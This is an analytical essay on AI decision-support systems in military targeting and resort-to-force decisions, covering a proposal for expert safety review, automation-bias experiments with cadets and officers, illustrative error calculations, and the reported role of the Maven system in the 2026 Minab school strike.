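# Expert risk assessment of AI decision-support systems used in military decisions on force

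## AI decision aids in decisions on force and the proposal to assess them

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to collect or analyse data and gives a person information, predictions or recommendations for a decision. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use them to sort drone footage, intercepted messages and satellite images, and in some cases to propose what to attack. A person still makes the decision, but acting on a wrong output can start a war or kill the wrong people. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) therefore propose that trained experts formally review the safety of these systems and repeat the review when circumstances change. Both work in the School of Engineering at the Australian National University (ANU). Zena Assaad studies the safety of people and machines working together, and Elizabeth Williams trained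 as a nuclear physicist.

AI-DSS can affect two kinds of decision. Resort to force is a state's decision to begin using armed force. Targeting is choosing, checking and approving what to attack during a conflict. The United Nations Charter governs resort to force, which it forbids with a few exceptions such as self-defence. International humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of hostilities, governs targeting. A head of government and a handful of ministers decide whether to resort to force, while commanders and their staffs make targeting decisions. An army at war makes thousands of targeting decisions and can count its errors if it chooses. Governments rarely decide to go to war, and Assaad and Williams point out that it may not be possible to test a system built for that decision realistically until the decision has to be made.

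### Inputs, outputs and users

AI decision-support systems use data such as satellite imagery, maps, communications, biometric records and audio signals. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts the systems by what they do with these data. Descriptive systems organise and present past data, predictive systems extend patterns in those data to what may happen next, and prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. Many products do more than one of these.

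In targeting, software that describes an object can differ only slightly from software that recommends how to respond to it. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of software that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A more advanced system would report with 85 percent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and would recommend long-range artillery. An officer then decides whether to fire. The law requires that a person, not the software, judge whether the vehicle is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Commanders are seldom the first to read such output, though. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work, so a commander who approves a strike relies on a long series of other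 people's interpretations.

A government watching a hostile neighbour might use AI to help decide whether to resort to force. Its warning software would compare satellite images, sensor readings and intercepted messages with peacetime patterns, and might report that the neighbour is probably preparing a missile attack. Analysts would pass the report to the head of government, who would have perhaps an hour to decide whether to strike first, raise the alert level or wait. Assaad and Williams base their analysis on an imagined system roughly like this. Some parts of such a system exist. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) mention reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and Silicon Valley contractors working with US special forces have tested tools that predict an adversary's attacks.

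Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, whereas an AI-DSS only produces an output and leaves the rest to a person. This difference in design can shrink in practice. The ICRC warns that when one system combines many analytical steps that used to involve people into a single recommendation, the user may only be able to approve or reject it. Militaries are also likely to use decision aids together with weapons that have autonomous functions. Erskine and Miller distinguish a further case, automated self-defence, in which a machine's response to an event such as a cyber attack could itself start a war. This case falls outside the definition of an AI-DSS because no one receives advice.

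### Machine learning in brief

Older decision aids follow rules that programmers wrote. A program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same input, and anyone can check the formula.

In machine learning, developers don't write the formula themselves but adjust a mathematical model until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, called the training data. In supervised learning, people label the examples beforehand ("missile", "truck"). In unsupervised learning, the model groups unlabelled data, and people may have to work out what the groups mean. The finished model returns a statistical estimate for each new input. In the ICRC's illustration, it identifies a missile by how closely an object matches those labelled "missile" in the training data.

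Performance therefore depends heavily on whether new data resemble the training data, and in war they often will not. Opponents hide, bluff and change their habits, and the ICRC notes that such behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete. Assaad and Williams raise a related worry that, in a crisis, a government may consult models trained on civilian data from peacetime.

General-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, belong to the same family. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and can then adapt them to a special task with comparatively little extra data. Erskine and Miller conclude that the models produce probable text, not truth, and that the same process generates both true and false statements. This understates what current models can do, since developers also train them with rewards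 for correct answers and they now solve very hard technical problems. The concern still applies to military users, because a false sentence is as fluent as a true one and the user may have no way to tell them apart by reading.

Assaad and Williams add that people choose the training data, design the training, decide how the outputs appear on the screen and determine when to update the model, which is easy to forget when talking about what "the AI" decided. This helps assessors, because they can question someone about each of those choices.

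### Known use in 2026

The US military uses AI decision aids heavily in targeting, and US officials talk about it freely. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported in September that the number of people using Maven, the Pentagon's platform for fusing data and speeding up targeting, had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. That is about 340 a day, but the figure does not separate targets that the software proposed from targets that people found by other means and then handled in it, so it measures the pace of the campaign better than the software's influence. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives more direct evidence of that influence, reporting that senior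 officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons. NATO has its own version of Maven, which it announced in August had reached full operational capability, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

Language models are also used in this work. In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios during the strikes on Iran. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, gives a similar account. Both rely on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, so they are not independent sources.

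There is much less evidence of AI-DSS use in decisions to resort to force. Assaad and Williams knew of no direct use in such decisions. Erskine and Miller call direct use "speculative", though they argue that it is imminent and inevitable. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who reviewed the public record up to September 2024, found few details about any use at the strategic level. This is only weak evidence that such use has not occurred, because governments deliberate about war in secret and would have little reason to announce that they had consulted such a system.

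All the ANU authors accept, however, that AI is already used indirectly, to help collect and analyse the intelligence leaders rely on. Intelligence agencies want to use it more. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that it has to move fast and be aggressive. *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that in October Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that AI's growing role in military affairs was coming at the expense of human judgement, including in the nuclear domain.

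The two kinds of decision are also hard to separate in the war with Iran. The Soufan Center places the use of Claude "in the lead-up to" the strikes, which began on 28 February 2026, a month after Assaad and Williams published their statement. If an analyst used Claude to simulate a campaign and a summary reached the people deciding whether to launch one, the model indirectly informed a resort-to-force decision. If planners ran the simulations only to prepare strikes that the president had already ordered, it did not. The tasks reported in the press are consistent with either possibility.

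### Safety, hazard, harm and risk

Assaad and Williams define safety as "the freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes", a definition they take from Nancy Leveson, an authority on system safety engineering. This is broader than the everyday sense. They count an unnecessary resort to force among the undesirable outcomes, so a warning system that runs without a fault but nudges a government into a needless war is unsafe.

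Harm is damage, such as deaths, destroyed homes or an unnecessary war. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood.

The imagined warning software shows how they relate. Suppose its developers trained it on data from quiet years, and the neighbour now holds an unusually large military exercise. The software reports a high probability of attack that the evidence does not support. This false estimate is a hazard, but it has not yet harmed anyone. Whether it does depends on conditions outside the software: how long the ministers have to decide, whether a second source contradicts the estimate, and whether an analyst with doubts speaks up. The chance of all these going wrong together may be small, but between nuclear-armed states the severity of the harm is so great that a small chance does not settle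 whether the risk is acceptable.

Assaad and Williams acknowledge that the wide definition creates a difficulty, because someone has to decide what counts as undesirable, and for whom. In a hospital or an airliner the answer is mostly obvious. But armed force is meant to harm someone, and a leader may choose to impose certain harms for a strategic goal. An assessor of a targeting system therefore can't treat every death as a failure, and has to specify which deaths count and whether to include outcomes such as escalation or the loss of one's own troops. Two competent teams could decide these questions differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same software.

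### The proposal and its two wordings

The proposal came out of a research project on AI and decisions to go to war, which Toni Erskine of the ANU led from 2022 to 2025 with funding from Australia's Department of Defence. Its researchers met for workshops in June 2023 and July 2024. They presented their draft recommendations to nine Australian officials, five of them from Defence, at a one-day roundtable. The officials commented, but the researchers alone are responsible for the text, which is not government policy.

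Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) gathered the results for the department, including the brief by Assaad and Williams among many others. An abridged version for the United Nations, also by Erskine and with the same title, responded to General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which had received most of the diplomatic attention until then. That request covers decision aids.

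Assaad and Williams start from the claim that AI makes decision aids more complex (they distinguish three kinds of complexity) and that the resulting faults do their damage by way of the people who read the outputs. They make four recommendations:

- Trained experts should examine the safety of an AI-DSS in a formal process and identify the points at which someone must examine it again.
- The examination should be broad enough to take in security, trust and legal liability along with technical faults.
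- Those who introduce a system should document what it does and what the people working alongside it are responsible for.
- States should consider policies that support safety, which may include an independent regulator.

The authors published these recommendations in both the 2025 policy brief and the January 2026 journal article, with small differences in the text.

| | 2025 policy brief | January 2026 article |
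|---|---|---|
| Name of the process | Risk assessment process | Safety review process |
| Who conducts it | Appropriately trained experts | The same, with a reference to the sociologist Jenny Davis on expertise |
| Possible results | Mitigations | Mitigations that support safe use, or a decision not to proceed |
| Re-assessment | Identify triggers | Identify triggers and ensure organisational support |
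| Training for operators | No mention | Appropriate training and education |

The change under "possible results" matters most. In the 2025 wording, the experts record safety concerns "so appropriate mitigations can be employed". A mitigation is a change to the system, its use or its users that lowers a risk, so this wording largely assumes that the system will enter service. An expert could still report that no mitigation would be enough, but an official in a hurry could read the brief as a request for a list of fixes. The 2026 wording makes refusal an ordinary result of the process, but it does not specify whether the experts can stop a system or only advise against it. Defence ministries will be slow to give them the power to stop one, and a minister may set aside a recommendation "not to proceed" if it is only advice.

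A re-assessment trigger is an event or measurement, set in advance, that requires a new assessment, such as a new version of the model or a move to a region that the training data did not cover. The phrase about organisational support matters because someone has to watch for these triggers, and someone has to have the staff, money and access to repeat the assessment, perhaps during a war, when users least want an interruption.

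Assaad and Williams address their recommendations to those who use AI-DSS in decisions on the resort to force, although they knew of no direct use there. The recommendations are not addressed to targeting, where AI-DSS are now used routinely, but little of the reasoning behind them applies only to the start of wars. Assaad and Williams borrow features of their imagined system from Lavender, software that Israel's forces have used to identify targets in Gaza. Other contributors to the 2025 collection also wanted broader risk assessment. Benjamin Zala of Monash University asked for it to cover early-warning intelligence, including that of allies without nuclear weapons, and Luba Zatsepina of Liverpool John Moores University asked for regular assessments of AI in nuclear command structures.

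Assaad and Williams ask that experts identify a system's risks before people rely on it, and an obvious objection is that this would cause delay. Ratcliffe, in remarks that DiMolfetta reports, said that the CIA cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists. That is true, but Assaad and Williams do not ask for one. Ratcliffe's approach of taking "smart risks" and correcting course also seems to need experts to identify risks first, since an agency can hardly correct course on a risk it never identified. The objection is stronger against a slow assessment than against any assessment, and how slow it would be depends on details that neither wording supplies. Assaad and Williams give no method for rating risks, no example of a trigger and no rule for who accepts the risk that remains after mitigation. They point to the controls on other high-hazard technologies for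 ideas, but name only nuclear technology.

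## How a faulty output changes a human decision

Several people usually handle a wrong output before anyone acts on it. For example, a targeting aid might mislabel a lorry loaded with steel pipes in a satellite image as a missile launcher. An analyst reads the label alongside whatever else the unit knows about the area, decides how far to trust it, and either looks for other evidence or moves on. A report then goes to an officer, who decides whether to order a strike. Someone can catch the mistake at any of these steps, but some steps can also make it harder to see.

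### From the screen to the order

The display limits what the user thinks about. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which aircraft have minutes of fuel left and an AI highlights one building on a screen full of structures. The software thus chooses which options the commander weighs. The commander may examine the highlighted building carefully and never ask about the others. A faulty ranking is therefore harder to catch than a faulty label, because the user can inspect a mislabelled lorry but may never look at a building that the software ranked too low.

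People then put the output into words. "Missile launcher, 85 percent" may mean that the software is right in 85 of 100 similar cases, or only that its internal score was 0.85, which can differ greatly from how often it is right. The analyst writes "probable launcher", and a summary for the commander says "launcher". Both edits are understandable, but the commander now has no sign that anyone was unsure.

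Software can also pass an error to other software. In the warning system that Assaad and Williams imagine, two sets of models, one for sensor data and one for reports and messages, contribute to a threat analysis. The analysis goes to the leader and to a third set of models, which proposes military responses. Assaad and Williams warn that an error in one component can have a domino effect on the rest. If an error made the threat analysis alarming, the leader would also receive a plan that fits the analysis, and might take the agreement as confirmation even though both came from the same mistake.

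### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst might report a lorry as a launcher because the software labelled it as one, or fail to look for a real launcher because the software missed it.

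Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is reliable, can also lead to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct output from the ship's combat system.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the conditions of use justifies. If an aid identifies vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time in open desert and 60 percent in a city, a calibrated user relies on it heavily in the desert and checks nearly everything in the city. The user must know both figures to do this, but possibly nobody knows them in a new war against an opponent who is trying to deceive the sensors.

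A good record can make users careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A user who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row has little reason to check the next one, so part of the benefit of improving the software can be lost because users check it less.

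### The aircraft experiments

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023) ran the best-known test of these tendencies in a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants used set features to judge whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In the test rounds, most participants received advice after answering and could then change their answer, while a control group received no advice. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, described to participants either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

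Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know. The rates include switches to correct advice, so they show which group was most open to persuasion by an AI but are only indirect evidence of which was most prone to automation bias.

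The 2026 study repeated the task in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The course director invited 529 cadets, offering a small amount of course credit, and 236 took part. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time (uncertainty range 4.4 to 12.1 percent) and the comparison group 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3 percent), after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

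That is decent evidence that the cadets resisted wrong advice better, but the reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would yield. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how seriously they took an aircraft-recognition test. The public had also answered in 2022, before chatbots were widely used. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task has not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI, though the second claim is least convincing for young people who have been to university.

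The study also reports "algorithm aversion" in about 44 percent of rounds for cadets and 45 percent for the public, but these figures are doubtful. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and the adviser was an AI in 44 percent of rounds, so about 519 easier rounds should have had AI advice. The percentages for cadets are based on 516. They therefore seem to include rounds in which a cadet identified the aircraft correctly, the AI agreed, and the cadet sensibly kept the answer. The true rate of aversion must be lower, perhaps much lower.

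Counting only changed answers also misses a danger. If a participant had already misidentified an aircraft and the AI then gave the same wrong answer, the participant's answer stayed the same, so the researchers recorded no automation bias. In combat, that false confirmation might persuade a hesitant officer to fire.

Aircraft recognition resembles some real military work, but the experiments left out most of the conditions in which that work is done. Participants faced no danger, answered to no superior officer, and could not cause a death by making a mistake. The advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than any force would tolerate, and participants never saw a long run of correct outputs that could teach them to trust the aid. The experiments also did not test errors of omission. The 8.3 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often officers will accept wrong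 targets in a war.

### Experiments on decisions to strike

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, Israeli researchers came closer to the real decision by running two experiments with a detailed replica of an aid that Israel's forces use in targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that in these experiments he, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found participants less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the aid than from human intelligence officers. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found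 no evidence of automation bias.

This result counts against the common assumption that soldiers rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. But comparing human and machine sources measures relative trust. If participants approved 70 percent of mistaken strikes proposed by human officers and 60 percent of those proposed by the aid (both figures are invented), they would trust the machine less than the officers but still approve far too many of its mistakes. Personnel who know that researchers are studying their decisions may also take more care than they would several nights into a campaign. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

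In an Australian experiment, labels like those of image-recognition software did not significantly improve decisions about whether to shoot when they were correct, or significantly worsen them when they were wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. Each watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some scenes had labels and others had none. In one set of scenes, participants decided wrongly more often when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle.

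The researchers' warning that labels could be wrong may have led participants to ignore them. The study could also have missed a moderate effect because it had only 81 participants. I think the participants' direct view of the scene matters most for interpreting the result. They could look at the stranger's hands, while an analyst who receives a list of names or a probability of attack has nothing comparable to look at.

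*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studied more senior people, but measured their attitudes instead of their decisions. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies many features of a scenario to estimate how much each one matters. Every officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. The descriptions varied features such as the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

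Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. The highest level lowered it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a mix of human and machine control. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." To check consistency, Lushenko showed the same scenario before and after the nine scenarios, and the ratings matched 87 percent of the time.

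Lushenko interprets the results as contradicting scholars who claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. A questionnaire can't settle this, because an officer may sincerely distrust AI and still approve the fortieth recommendation of a shift without checking it. The scenarios also stated the technology's precision and how many civilians it killed, which an officer facing a doubtful output would want to know but usually doesn't. Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, but its scenario is a war already under way, so the results reveal little about whether officers would trust an AI's advice on starting one.

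### Time pressure, stress, opacity and workload

Time pressure makes automation bias more likely because checking a recommendation takes longer than accepting it. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiments, participants had seven seconds instead of ten and could see less of the aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn found that this raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and about 4 points when it was a human analyst. The pressure seems to have made people more willing to take advice, whether it came from an AI or a human. The effect is small, and the results don't show how much came from haste and how much from the hidden features. They also don't show what happens when the time for a decision falls from an hour to a minute.

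Workload has much the same effect, even without a deadline. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI generates 50 a day. A unit would go from one new target every three and a half days to one every half hour, and each target would get less scrutiny unless the unit gained a great many analysts. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) likewise say that speed can distort oversight, as can cognitive bias and system error.

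An operator who checks an output too briefly may be following a commander's decision. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to review each suggestion from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders order staff to treat every output above a certain score as a target, the staff may follow the procedure perfectly and still approve many bad targets, and training them to be more sceptical would do little to prevent this.

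Stress is the least studied of these pressures. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce lack of sleep or anxiety, and the aircraft experiments put nobody in danger. Stress could plausibly make a user more likely to accept whatever answer is on the screen. It could also lead a frightened crew to believe in the threat they already expect over a correct output, as Kahn and colleagues say happened on the Vincennes. None of these experiments shows which reaction is more common.

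Opacity means that users cannot see why a system produced an output. In the Israeli experiments, it seems to have made people more reluctant to use the aid, since the reluctance disappeared once they had more information. *Black Box Warfare* also says that explanations led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But an explanation that makes people more willing to accept correct outputs may also make them more willing to accept wrong ones. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs encouraged users to verify the output independently, while explanations that were simplistic or mentally demanding could increase misplaced trust. In the case of the lorry, a sentence saying that the software detected "a long cylindrical load" would sound convincing, but it would also be true of the pipes. A link to the original image would help more if the analyst had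 time to open it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a targeting aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5 percent, or 50, are wrong. If users accept 20 percent of the wrong ones, they make 10 wrong decisions. If haste raises that rate to 80 percent, they make 40, even though the software has not changed.

Improving the software may not help if users become less careful. Suppose engineers reduce the aid's error rate from 5 to 2 percent, leaving 20 wrong recommendations out of 1,000. If users now check less and accept half of them, they still make 10 wrong decisions.

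Many forces would respond by adding a second reviewer. If this reviewer judged independently and also accepted 20 percent of wrong recommendations, only 2 of the 10 errors would get through. But those 10 are the errors that looked right to a competent person using the available data, so a second competent person using the same data would probably accept most of them, and might accept 9. Anyone who looks at the same image of the lorry sees the same cylinders. A photograph from another angle, or a report from someone who saw the lorry being loaded, could expose the mistake. Even an independent reviewer, if rushed into accepting 80 percent of wrong recommendations, would let 32 of the 40 errors through.

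The example so far counts only the harm an aid causes, but an aid can also correct mistakes people would make without it. Horowitz and Kahn found signs of this among the participants least confident in their own ability. These participants were more likely to change a wrong answer when the AI suggested a correction, and their accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

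To include the benefit of the aid correcting human errors, suppose that analysts working alone would misjudge 8 percent of the 1,000 cases, or 80. Careful users accept half of the aid's correct answers in those cases, while hurried users accept 80 percent of all its answers, right or wrong. The table also shows the results if the enemy learns to deceive the sensors and the aid's error rate rises from 5 to 20 percent.

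| Illustrative case | Wrong recommendations accepted | Analysts' own errors left uncorrected | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Aid wrong in 5%, careful users | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Aid wrong in 5%, hurried users | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Aid wrong in 20%, careful users | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| Aid wrong in 20%, hurried users | 160 | 13 | 173 |

When the aid is wrong in only 5 percent of cases, hurried users do almost as well as careful ones, and both do better than analysts without an aid. When the error rate rises to 20 percent, careful users still do slightly better than analysts without an aid, but hurried users make more than twice as many mistakes. Checking therefore protects against the aid getting worse without anyone noticing. A commander who saw only the results at 5 percent might reasonably conclude that checking wastes time, and it is easy to stop checking after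 a long period without problems.

In the totals, a missed launcher and a strike on a civilian lorry each count as one error, though few people would consider them equally serious. Errors from an aid may also cluster, because the software can repeat the same mistake wherever similar lorries appear, while analysts working separately are more likely to make different mistakes. The calculation also doesn't apply to decisions about whether to resort to force, because a government that faces one warning in a decade can't average its errors over many cases.

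### Misplaced responsibility and predicted permissibility

Erskine discusses errors of judgement that could occur even when every output is accurate. She describes two ways relying on AI could weaken the norms that restrain states from going to war.

One risk she describes is misplaced responsibility. Leaders may have the "reassuring illusion" that a decision aid can replace them as the responsible agent. A prime minister who believes the system has in some sense made the judgement may feel less of the burden that would otherwise make them hesitate. Dobos and colleagues discuss a similar idea in targeting under the name moral buffering, where people who act on a machine's advice can share the blame with it and so protect themselves from guilt.

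The other risk is predicted permissibility. Whether a state may lawfully or morally go to war depends on contested judgements, such as whether an attack is imminent and whether force is the last resort. An aid that reports a 91 percent probability of attack gives a precise answer to only one part of this problem. Leaders may treat that figure as settling the whole question, and stop considering other explanations or responses. In Erskine's terms, the system adds unwarranted "certainty and singularity" to the judgement.

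None of the experiments measured how responsible participants felt, so they offer only indirect evidence on misplaced responsibility. If an aid made people feel less responsible, one might expect them to approve strikes more readily, especially when many civilians could die and the moral burden was heaviest. The Israeli personnel did the opposite. Some officers in Lushenko's study also raised accountability unprompted, and one demanded more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". These findings are modest evidence against the risk among military professionals who decide on individual strikes. They may not apply to a cabinet, where ministers already share responsibility with one another and with their intelligence agencies, and could shift some of it to an aid as well.

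Erskine's claim about predicted permissibility remains almost untested. The aircraft were either friendly or hostile, and the Australian researchers chose scenes with a presumed correct decision under the rules of engagement. Such tasks can test whether people accept a wrong answer, but not whether they come to believe wrongly that a question has only one answer. The Israeli strike decisions come closest because they required weighing military gain against civilian harm, but they still concerned a single strike in a war. To test the claim, researchers could give officials the same intelligence file with and without a machine's probability, then compare how many explanations and responses each group considered. The effect might appear even if both groups made the same final choice.

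Erskine recommends teaching leaders how these systems work and that their outputs are "data-driven guesses". She also wants designers to avoid making the systems seem human and to build in reminders that the user remains responsible. The cadets' resistance to wrong advice gives some support to education, though theirs lasts years. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge may be worse than none. It compares different people rather than following the same people as they learn, so it can't show what a course would do. Still, a minister after a single afternoon's briefing on AI may be closer to the middle of that curve, where people were most likely to change their answers, than to the high-knowledge end.

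## The Minab school strike and earlier failures

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on a school day. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that the Maven software had put the site on a list of recommended targets and that some staff had trusted it too much. The physical evidence about the strike is strong, but the evidence about Maven's role comes mostly from anonymous officials describing a review that the Pentagon had not published by late October.

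### The strike

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a dividing wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Anyone using a map from 2012 would have thought the building was part of the base.

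The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, published its findings in September. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026) quotes them at length. The mission found that the strike took place between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning and counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor, and a second struck the upper floor shortly afterwards, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile.

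The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". The missiles hit their target, so the error lay in what planners believed about the building, and more accurate missile guidance would not have saved anyone.

At first neither attacker claimed the strike, and an Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the military was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reported that by 5 March US military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The administration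 had still not directly accepted responsibility in September, according to an Associated Press story in The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

### The death toll

Estimates of the number killed range from about 150 to 175. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) notes that an internet blackout in Iran made the early figures hard to check. Later counts appear in Shalev (2026), *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

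| Who gave the figure | Killed | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary, 3 March | 150, adding up its categories | "At least 110", but 66 boys and 54 girls make 120 | Amnesty International |
| Iranian authorities | 168 | Photographs of 119 | Amnesty International |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, though the listed categories add up to 155 | 120 | Shalev |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 | EconoTimes |

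The highest death toll, at least 175, comes from Farida Shaheed, the UN special rapporteur on education, in a UN transcript. The Associated Press reports that the mission counted at least 178 deaths in two strikes that day. The other strike, on a sports centre and homes in the city of Lamerd, killed 22 people, which leaves at least 156 deaths at the school. CENTCOM denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

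### How the school became a target

Bloomberg published the fullest account in September 2026, drawing on officials with direct knowledge of the internal review. *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology"; Калинин, 2026) summarises it in Russian, and EconoTimes adds some details.

By this account, the mistake was years old when the war began. US military intelligence had classified the land as an IRGC facility, and nobody corrected the entry after the school was walled off. Almost ten years of satellite images showed the new walls and entrances, and a building in open use as a school. In 2019 a US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database planners used for targeting, so US intelligence had the correct information for at least six years, but it did not reach the planners.

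Maven combines data from more than 150 sources. Bloomberg's sources said Maven included the site among the recommended targets for the first day and cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff expected the software to detect old or contradictory intelligence by itself. If so, automation bias led them into an error of omission.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught the mistake, but the Pentagon had cut their number by about 90 percent. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on the team checked the site. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so one person on a twelve-hour shift would have had about two minutes for each target, while ten people would have had about twenty. These estimates apply more to the weeks that followed than to the first day, because the team could have reviewed much of the first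 day's list before the war.

Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that the software ordered the attack. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings on who approved the strike, what Maven displayed about the site or how long anyone examined it.

CNN's sources gave a different account of the human failure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, they said senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. Bloomberg quoted a Pentagon official who said they had been confident in their intelligence. Both accounts could be true of different people, but they call for different remedies. Training might help an analyst who trusts a screen too much, though it would do little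 about a commander who knows the data are old and strikes anyway.

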